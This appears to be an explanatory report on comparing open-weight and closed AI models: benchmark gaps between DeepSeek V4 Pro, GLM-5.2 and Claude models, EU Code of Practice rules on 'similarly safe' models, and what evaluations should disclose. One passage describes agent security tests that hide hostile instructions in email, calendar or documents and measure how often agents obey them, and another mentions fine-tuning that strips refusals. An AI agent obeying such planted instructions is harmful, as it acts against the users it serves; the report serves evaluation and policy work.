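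The calculation also gives each model a single rating, so it assumes that Opus has the same advantage on every task, even though V4 Pro scored slightly higher on the mathematics problems. The margins cover chance variation within CAISI's tests but not the effect of choosing different tests.

By the same ratings, V4 Pro leads the small closed model GPT-5.4 mini by 51 points, about the margin of error for that lead, so the two are close to a tie.

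### DeepSeek's report has the same order

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's technical report, gives scores for V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 on 21 tests, with Opus leading on 13 and V4 Pro on 8. The report says that V4 Pro's reasoning trails the leading models by about three to six months, and that in DeepSeek's internal tests of agents it approaches the older Opus 4.5. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* finds this broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month US lead. The developer and the government tester disagree about the size of the gap, but neither puts V4 Pro ahead overall.

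The order reverses on individual tests. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual knowledge, DeepSeek reports 57.9% for V4 Pro and 46.2% for Opus. That lead would be nearly three standard errors even if the test had only 300 questions. On CAISI's hacking puzzles, Opus leads by 14 points. V4 Pro therefore appears to be better than Opus at recalling facts but worse at hacking, although different testers produced the two results.

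### Four possible causes

The larger gap in CAISI's results could come from the choice of tests, CAISI's scaffold or token budgets, or DeepSeek having trained on tasks like those in its own report.

DeepSeek and CAISI both report results on SWE-Bench Verified, so the choice of test can't explain why they differ there. DeepSeek reports 80.6% for V4 Pro and 80.8% for Opus, while CAISI found a wider gap, with 74% for V4 Pro and 79% for Opus. DeepSeek ran V4 Pro in its own framework with up to 500 steps, while CAISI used a simple ReAct agent with 500,000 weighted tokens, and this setup may have lowered V4 Pro's score more than Opus's. But V4 Pro's standard error on this test was 2.8 points, so chance could account for much of the change in the gap.

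The three largest gaps are also hard to explain. A simple scaffold might lower scores on PortBench and CTF-Archive, but ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles, and CAISI does not list it among the tests with an agent budget. Keeping the questions private might contribute to the gaps on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, but CAISI describes CTF-Archive as public. The pattern is consistent with a model that is weaker in these areas, a developer that trained hard for the tests it reports, or some of both.

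CAISI checked that it was running V4 Pro properly by reproducing DeepSeek's result on GPQA Diamond. This makes a serious serving error unlikely, but it doesn't show whether CAISI's agent suits the model, because GPQA is a multiple-choice test.

Separating the causes would take more runs. Evaluators could run DeepSeek's agent tests with CAISI's scaffold and budget, and CAISI's tests with DeepSeek's framework. They could also write new questions in the format of DeepSeek's chosen tests to see whether V4 Pro's skill carries over, and fine-tune both models identically to see how much of the gap comes from practice. Nobody has published this set of results for V4 Pro and Opus 4.6.

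### What the critics say

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object that three tests produce most of CAISI's gap and that each has a weakness. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive and estimated the rest. PortBench is private, so outsiders can't inspect it. CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. They also argue that a fixed token budget and a plain command-line loop understate what models can do in products such as Claude Code, which developers train them to use. They cite the software project Bun, which switched programming languages with a million lines of changes while benchmarks suggested that models could not yet do such work.

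CAISI's main defense is that it committed to its test suite before seeing the results. This is a good answer to the suspicion that a US agency picked tests a Chinese model would fail. DeepSeek's report contains no similar commitment. But a suite fixed in advance can still be unrepresentative, and giving abstract reasoning a fifth of the weight is debatable no matter when CAISI decided on it. Keeping PortBench private stops developers from training on its questions, but it also stops outsiders from checking it for unfair tasks.

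The scaffold objection is valid for products, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the gap. A plain scaffold probably lowers every model's score, and it would exaggerate the gap only if it lowered V4 Pro's score more. This is possible because scaffolds affect models unequally, but Brand and Lambert don't measure it. GPT-5.5 scored 78% on PortBench with the same plain scaffold, so the scaffold doesn't make the task impossible.

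Brand thinks open models are closer to closed ones in real performance than Lambert does. A month earlier, in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) had presumed that the developers of leading Chinese open models focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading US labs do. He thinks Chinese developers can keep up wherever someone can build a training environment that resembles the test, and he names ARC-AGI-2 as a test where open models are very far behind. He also calls it naive to explain their success by overfitting alone.

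### Estimates of the lag

Other estimates of the lag range widely. Brand and Lambert read Epoch AI's capability index as showing a gap of three to seven months since DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025. Epoch AI gives an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. A Mozilla report put the lag at four months, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. Some of these figures compare Chinese models with American ones, and others compare open models with closed ones. The two comparisons overlap but are not the same.

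Even a single tester's estimate of the gap between open and closed models depends on the subject tested. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, a model six months older, but similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 matches the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's separate index of hacking skill. A hacking estimate is more useful to someone worried about cyberattacks, since the overall figure also includes school mathematics.

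### Kimi K2 Thinking

In an earlier CAISI evaluation, from December 2025, the ranking of an open and a closed model reversed more clearly between tests. The open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking led Claude Opus 4 on three of eight tests and trailed on the other five. It led by 10.9 and 17.6 points on the two mathematics tests. Pooling their 88 problems gives a rough 95% interval of 2 to 24 points for its lead. It trailed by 10.5 points on SWE-Bench Verified. The 95% interval for that gap would be 3 to 18 points if both models' standard errors were like V4 Pro's on the same test.

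The same organization tested both models and found Kimi better at mathematics and Opus better at repairing software. Which one ranks higher overall depends almost entirely on how the tests are weighted. The unweighted average over the eight tests is 72.6% for Kimi and 72.8% for Opus. Weighting CAISI's four subjects equally puts Opus ahead by about 1.7 points, and leaving out hacking puts Kimi ahead by about the same amount.

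CAISI wrote in its summary that Kimi still performed worse than even older US models on agentic hacking and software tasks. This is accurate for Opus 4, and it is more useful than an overall rank because it specifies the areas tested.

### Z.ai's coding claim for GLM-5.2

Z.ai said in June 2026 that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at similar token use. Its announcement, *GLM-5.2* (2026), reports a score of 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 85.0 for Opus 4.8. On FrontierSWE, a test of projects that take hours or tens of hours, it reports that GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 1% but led GPT-5.5 by 1% and Opus 4.7 by 11%.

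CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for coding, if coding includes hacking, but disputed the comparison with Claude. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 60% for the older Opus 4.6 in the spring evaluation. On SWE-Bench Verified, it trailed Opus 4.8 by 11.8 points.

Z.ai also ranked Opus 4.8 above GLM-5.2, but the gap was wider on PortBench. The change was larger for GPT-5.5, which led GLM-5.2 by 36 points on PortBench. In Z.ai's figures, GPT-5.5 trailed by 1%, which is too little to give GLM-5.2 a clear lead.

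The best candidate for a reversal is Opus 4.7, which Z.ai placed 11% behind GLM-5.2. CAISI's capability results don't include Opus 4.7. Its predecessor and successor both scored about 60% on PortBench, so it would probably have beaten GLM-5.2 comfortably, but the rule requires scores for the same two models.

The dispute has the same possible causes as the one over V4 Pro. In addition, Z.ai's claim is about performance at similar token use, whereas CAISI set a maximum budget for each model and let it use any amount up to that limit. A model that does well with few tokens could look better in Z.ai's comparison, even on identical tasks.

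### New post-training for an old base

A developer can change a ranking by training an existing model further. DeepSeek's V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters and V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion. On the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, the April version of Flash scored 40 and the April version of Pro scored 44. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that a newly fine-tuned Flash scored 50 at the end of July. Further training had moved the smaller model ahead of the larger one, so the April ranking was a poor guide to how well each could eventually score. Flash may not have stayed ahead for long, since Z.ai's later tables list an August version of V4 Pro.

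GLM-5.3 is a similar case. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai improved the model's coding through post-training without replacing the underlying model. In *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai reports a score of 88.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which moves the model from 4 points behind Opus 4.8 to 3 points ahead. Chance could easily produce differences that small unless the test had close to a thousand tasks. The change in hacking skill matters more for safety. Z.ai says this skill developed faster than expected as post-training increased, and that GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of building exploits.

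### Answer style in Chatbot Arena

An older case involves a correction to a ranking rather than a new test. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Voters tend to favor long answers with headings and lists, so a model can gain votes through presentation. In August 2024 the site published an adjusted ranking that estimated the effect of style along with each model's strength:

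$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma\big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \beta\,(x_A - x_B)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's strength, $x$ measures the length and formatting of its answer, and $\beta$ is the estimated effect of style on voters' choices. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B rose.

The votes and models were the same in both rankings, so only the adjustment can explain the change. It is less certain that the adjusted order is better, because longer answers sometimes contain more useful information. In those cases, adjusting for length also removes some real quality, which is another example of over-adjustment. The votes also measure people's preferences, not capability or safety.

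### Reversals in safety rankings

Experiments have produced clear reversals in safety rankings too. Llama 3.1 405B and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 0.5B swapped places after Dombrowski and colleagues trained them further to remove refusals. Two reasoning versions of one Qwen model also swapped places after Huang and colleagues gave both the same safety training. The differences between the two versions, both before and after that training, were much larger than chance would produce on a thousand questions. Giving models the same harmless fine-tuning has also changed their order on safety tests, as has changing the scaffold.

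All of these are research results on models that somebody modified or placed in a new scaffold. A leaderboard would be better evidence about the rankings people read if it ranked current open and closed models on safety, then published a new order after correcting for capability, filters or refusals.

GLM-5.2 fell behind the closed US models in CAISI's agent security tests when CAISI used stronger attacks. The tests hide hostile instructions in an agent's email, calendar or documents and measure how often the agent obeys them. CAISI first used the most effective of 31 public attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 never obeyed, so it matched or beat every other model. CAISI then used a program that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed US ones. The evidence for this second ranking is narrower, because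 the tailored attacks covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the instructions, and the closed models had their system-level safeguards on.

Clear ranking reversals among leading released models are therefore better documented for capability than for safety. This difference may reflect what testers publish more than how stable safety rankings are. For example, we can't tell from the Artificial Analysis safety index whether its ranking would stay the same if both open and closed models had filters, or if neither did.

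## What must a comparison disclose before it guides a decision?

In the European Union, a comparison between two models can determine whether a developer has to bring in outside testers. The rule is in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), part of a code that helps developers show they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The chapter sets out what the makers of the most advanced models should do about "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

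The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are not on the list. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers that don't sign must show compliance another way and may get more requests for information and access to their models.

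Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these obligations by evaluating models, restricting their sale and fining developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The July 2025 wording still appears to apply, since a legal analysis of another part of the chapter that the Commission published in late October 2026 (*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*) treats the original measures as current.

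### The rule on "similarly safe or safer" models

A developer can claim that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one, called the safe reference model. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, includes the conditions. The reference model must meet three:

- It was on the market before the chapter came out, or it has been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office.
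- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- Nothing else gives reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The Code assumes that developers know enough about their own models. For anyone else's model, it assumes this only if the developer has all the information needed for a full risk assessment, including the weights. A competitor's closed model will therefore rarely qualify. A developer that downloads an open-weight model gets the weights but usually not the training data or the original developer's test results, so it would have to argue that it knows enough.

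The new model must also meet three conditions. First, the developer must not foresee a materially different way for the harm to happen. Second, on lightweight benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities specific to the risk, the new model must score no higher than the reference model, apart from negligible error and minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. Third, the developer must not know of any difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. Where information is missing or measurements are noisy, the developer must allow a wide enough safety margin.

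Under the Code, a model that qualifies for a given risk doesn't need independent external evaluation for that risk. Its developer also doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to study that risk after release, whether to the model itself or to the version with the fewest safeguards. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk the developer has identified, the developer can skip the six-monthly update of its report to the AI Office. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of that report. The developer must still justify the claim to the AI Office, and if the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

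These exemptions remove much of the information outsiders would need to check the comparison. If a developer wrongly concludes that its new model is no more capable than the old one, the AI Office may notice the mistake, but independent evaluators and the public are less likely to.

Any of the errors described in earlier sections could lead to a wrong conclusion here. Suppose the reference model scores 40% on a hacking benchmark, while the new model scores 38% because it refuses many tasks and would score 52% if it refused none. Counting refusals as failures would make the more dangerous model look eligible. To guard against this, the Code requires strong elicitation and directs developers to give their testers the resources to find refusals that artificially lower capability estimates.

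A developer also has a better chance of passing if it runs only a few benchmarks. If two models are equally capable and each is equally likely to score higher on any one benchmark, the new model has a 25% chance of scoring no higher on either of two independent benchmarks. With ten, the chance of scoring no higher on any of them falls to 0.1%. The allowance for error reduces this advantage but doesn't eliminate it.

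Benchmark scores alone can't justify treating an open-weight model as similar to a closed one. The Code lists how a developer releases a model and how easily people can remove its guardrails as possible sources of risk. An open-weight model with the same scores as a closed reference model could fail the last condition because its users can retrain it and run it without filters.

A different exemption depends directly on a comparison with open-weight models. Developers don't have to follow the Code's rules on protecting a model from theft if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is presumably that a thief would gain little. But the provision sets no test for "inferior", and a closed model might trail an open one in mathematics while leading every open one in hacking.

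Some developers' safety policies also contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which address whether to go ahead with a more capable model because competitors have released potentially unsafe ones. OpenAI made a related comparison with existing models when it considered added risk in its gpt-oss decision. The AI Office told signatories at a July 2026 meeting that developers should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

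### Results before and after safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by FAR.AI in 2025, proposes that developers test every advanced model before and after adding safeguards and report both sets of results. The first set shows what an attacker could get if the safeguards failed, and the second shows whether the model refuses dangerous requests, including under attack. At a minimum, developers would disclose whether a model crosses a capability threshold set in advance, and government institutes would get access to the version without safeguards.

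When the proposal came out, few developers had reported results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI had done so for its o1 model. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude but published no results with safeguards. Google had published results for Gemini 1.5 with safeguards but none for a low-refusal version. DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation for R1.

A small case study of four closed models from 2024 shows how to use the two results together. Because of its age and size, it illustrates the method but isn't a guide to current models. The first column of figures gives each model's accuracy on WMDP's chemistry questions, which are harmless enough not to trigger refusals. The second gives the share of requests each model complied with after the researchers rewrote the questions to be openly dangerous.

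| Model | Accuracy | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

The case study applies thresholds of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance. GPT-4o exceeds both, which makes it a serious concern. o1 exceeds only the accuracy threshold, so it appears safe behind a controlled service as long as nobody steals or retrains its weights. Claude and Gemini exceed neither and might be safe even with wider access.

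Multiplying the two columns gives about 0.36 for GPT-4o and at most 0.11 for o1. If both models complied with every request, their scores would be about equal, at 0.70 to 0.75. A table of compliance rates alone would put o1 in the same group as Gemini, although o1 had far more knowledge of chemistry than Gemini.

The case study acknowledges that its thresholds are arbitrary, and they affect the result. With an accuracy threshold of 50%, Claude would join o1 in the group of models whose weights need protection. The researchers also had no access to models without safeguards, so the accuracy figures come from the released versions. If safety training had reduced a model's knowledge of chemistry, the test would not measure what it knew before. All four models are closed, so the compliance rates may reflect both refusal training and the services' filters.

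The EU has adopted part of the proposal. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, the paper behind the case study, welcomed a draft of the Code that required developers to compare a model's risk with and without safeguards. The final text calls for a comparison between the risk with safeguards and the risk with the model "fully elicited". Developers send that comparison to the AI Office, while the public gets at most a summary, from which developers may remove sensitive details.

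### Can outsiders compare closed models at all?

Michaelov and colleagues argue that closed models, as companies offer them today, are generally unsuitable for scientific comparison. One reason they give is that hidden prompts and filters create the credit assignment problem described earlier. Another is that developers change their models and withdraw old ones. The two versions of GPT-3.5 whose results differed so much on prime numbers are no longer available, so nobody can repeat that test. Developers also rarely disclose the hardware, software or compression they use to run a model, all of which can affect its answers.

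Developers could fix much of this by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period, and offering the model without the surrounding system. If they made only the first two changes, researchers could compare whole products but still couldn't say why one did better. Until developers make these changes, Michaelov and colleagues advise readers to be skeptical of comparisons involving closed models and reviewers to reject papers that don't deal with these problems.

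They make an exception for existence proofs, in which a single success shows that a system can do something. This matters for tests of dangerous capability. If a closed model builds a working exploit, the result is informative even if nobody can repeat it next year. A failure is much less informative, because a filter or a hidden instruction may have caused it. Outsiders can therefore treat a closed model's successes as a lower limit on what the system can do, but they can't use its failures to rank it below an open model.

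The argument is strongest for researchers who can use only the public service, since government evaluators can get more access. CAISI and UK AISI tested closed models with the system-level safeguards off, which removes one of the largest sources of confusion. An evaluator with enough access could also use a fixed version, examine refusals and test a helpful-only model. Under the EU Code, developers should give external evaluators this kind of access where appropriate, and 20 business days is considered enough time for most evaluations. The Commission can also legally demand documents and run its own tests, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*.

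Refusing to compare closed models would also have a drawback, because governments have to make decisions about them anyway. A careful comparison by an evaluator with privileged access is better evidence than a developer's own claim or a test through a public service.

But other researchers can't check much of such a comparison. They can download GLM-5.2 and repeat CAISI's tests on it where the tasks are public, but they can't test GPT-5.5 with its filters off. They also can't confirm that the version CAISI received matches the one customers use, that every filter was off, or how many refusals remained in the scores. Even the evaluator may not know what was in the training data, so neither the evaluator nor other researchers can rule out that a model was trained on the test tasks.

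Publishing a random sample of test transcripts would let outsiders look for refusals and technical faults. The Code already requires developers to give the AI Office at least five transcripts from each relevant evaluation, but it doesn't require them to publish any. A second institute with the same access could also repeat the main tests. Neither step would make a closed model as easy to check as an open one.

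### Nine disclosures

Readers can't correct for a difference in test conditions unless they know about it. The table lists what a published comparison should disclose for each model and the mistake each item helps to prevent.

| Disclosure | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| **Target question:** risk as deployed, risk after modification, potential of the base or effect of post-training | Using the answer to one question to settle another |
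| **Model version:** exact version and test dates | Applying a score to a model that has since changed |
| **Safeguards setting:** which filters and other protections were on | Crediting a filter's work to the model's training |
| **Treatment of refusals:** how many there were and how they counted | Mistaking unwillingness for inability |
| **Scaffold and budget:** the program, tools and limits on tokens, steps and time | Mistaking a poor fit or an early cutoff for a lack of skill |
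| **Elicitation effort:** prompts tried, attempts allowed and any fine-tuning | Ranking a model low because testers put less work into it |
| **Serving details:** who ran the model, with what software and compression | Blaming the model for a fault in how somebody ran it |
| **Benchmark selection:** every test run, when the testers chose it and its weight | Creating a lead by choosing favorable tests |
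| **Uncertainty:** number of tasks, repeated runs and margins of error | Presenting a tie as a ranking |

Testers can disclose all this without publishing dangerous prompts or answers. Committing to the benchmarks in advance, as CAISI did, makes the eighth item more convincing.

The Code already asks signatories to give the AI Office much of this information, including how they ran and scored each evaluation and elicited the model's capabilities. But disclosure reveals differences between tests without removing them. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) finds that developers' biological evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model would help someone cause biological harm.

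Martino Lena argues that developers should also disclose their judgments, such as what they mean by "safe", what they count as a conclusive evaluation and when they stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. The Code requires signatories to record key decisions, but they must show those records only to the AI Office, and only on request.

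### An invented headline

Suppose a journalist writes that "closed model Cedar is three times safer than open model Larch". Both models are imaginary. The claim is based on a test of 200 harmful hacking tasks, of which Cedar completed 10% and Larch 30%. The testers later publish the details of the test.

| | Cedar | Larch |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks blocked by a filter | 100 | No filter |
| Tasks refused by the model | 60 | 0 |
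| Tasks attempted | 40 | 200 |
| Tasks completed | 20 | 60 |

Chance does not explain the gap. With 200 tasks per model, the 95% interval for the difference is about 12 to 28 points. The "three times" ratio is less certain and could plausibly be anywhere from 1.9 to 4.8.

The target question and the safeguards setting limit what the headline can mean. The test measured what people could get from Cedar's public service and from Larch run without filters, if they asked once and didn't try to get around a refusal. It did not measure which developer trained its model better, because Cedar's filter stopped half the requests before they reached the model.

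How a comparison treats refusals matters even more. Cedar completed half of the tasks it attempted, compared with Larch's 30%, though Cedar may have attempted easier ones. Without refusals or filter interventions, Cedar could have scored anywhere from 10% to 90%, so the test can't show which model is better at hacking.

Other disclosures weaken the headline. The testers accessed Cedar in March through a name that always points to the latest version. Its developer updated the model in May, so the 10% may not describe the service on sale in June. The testers ran a compressed version of Larch, which may have lowered its score. Cedar's developer supplied a prompt for the test, but nobody adjusted the prompt for Larch. The testers ran four hacking tests, and the story used the one with the widest gap.

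Now suppose Cedar's developer gives a government institute a helpful-only version with the filters off, and that version completes 45% of the same tasks. Cedar now scores 15 points above Larch, with an interval of about 6 to 24, so the order reverses. But the institute finds that Larch ran out of tokens on 50 of the tasks it failed. With a larger budget, Larch could score from 30% to 55%, so the institute would have to rerun those 50 tasks before deciding which model is more capable.
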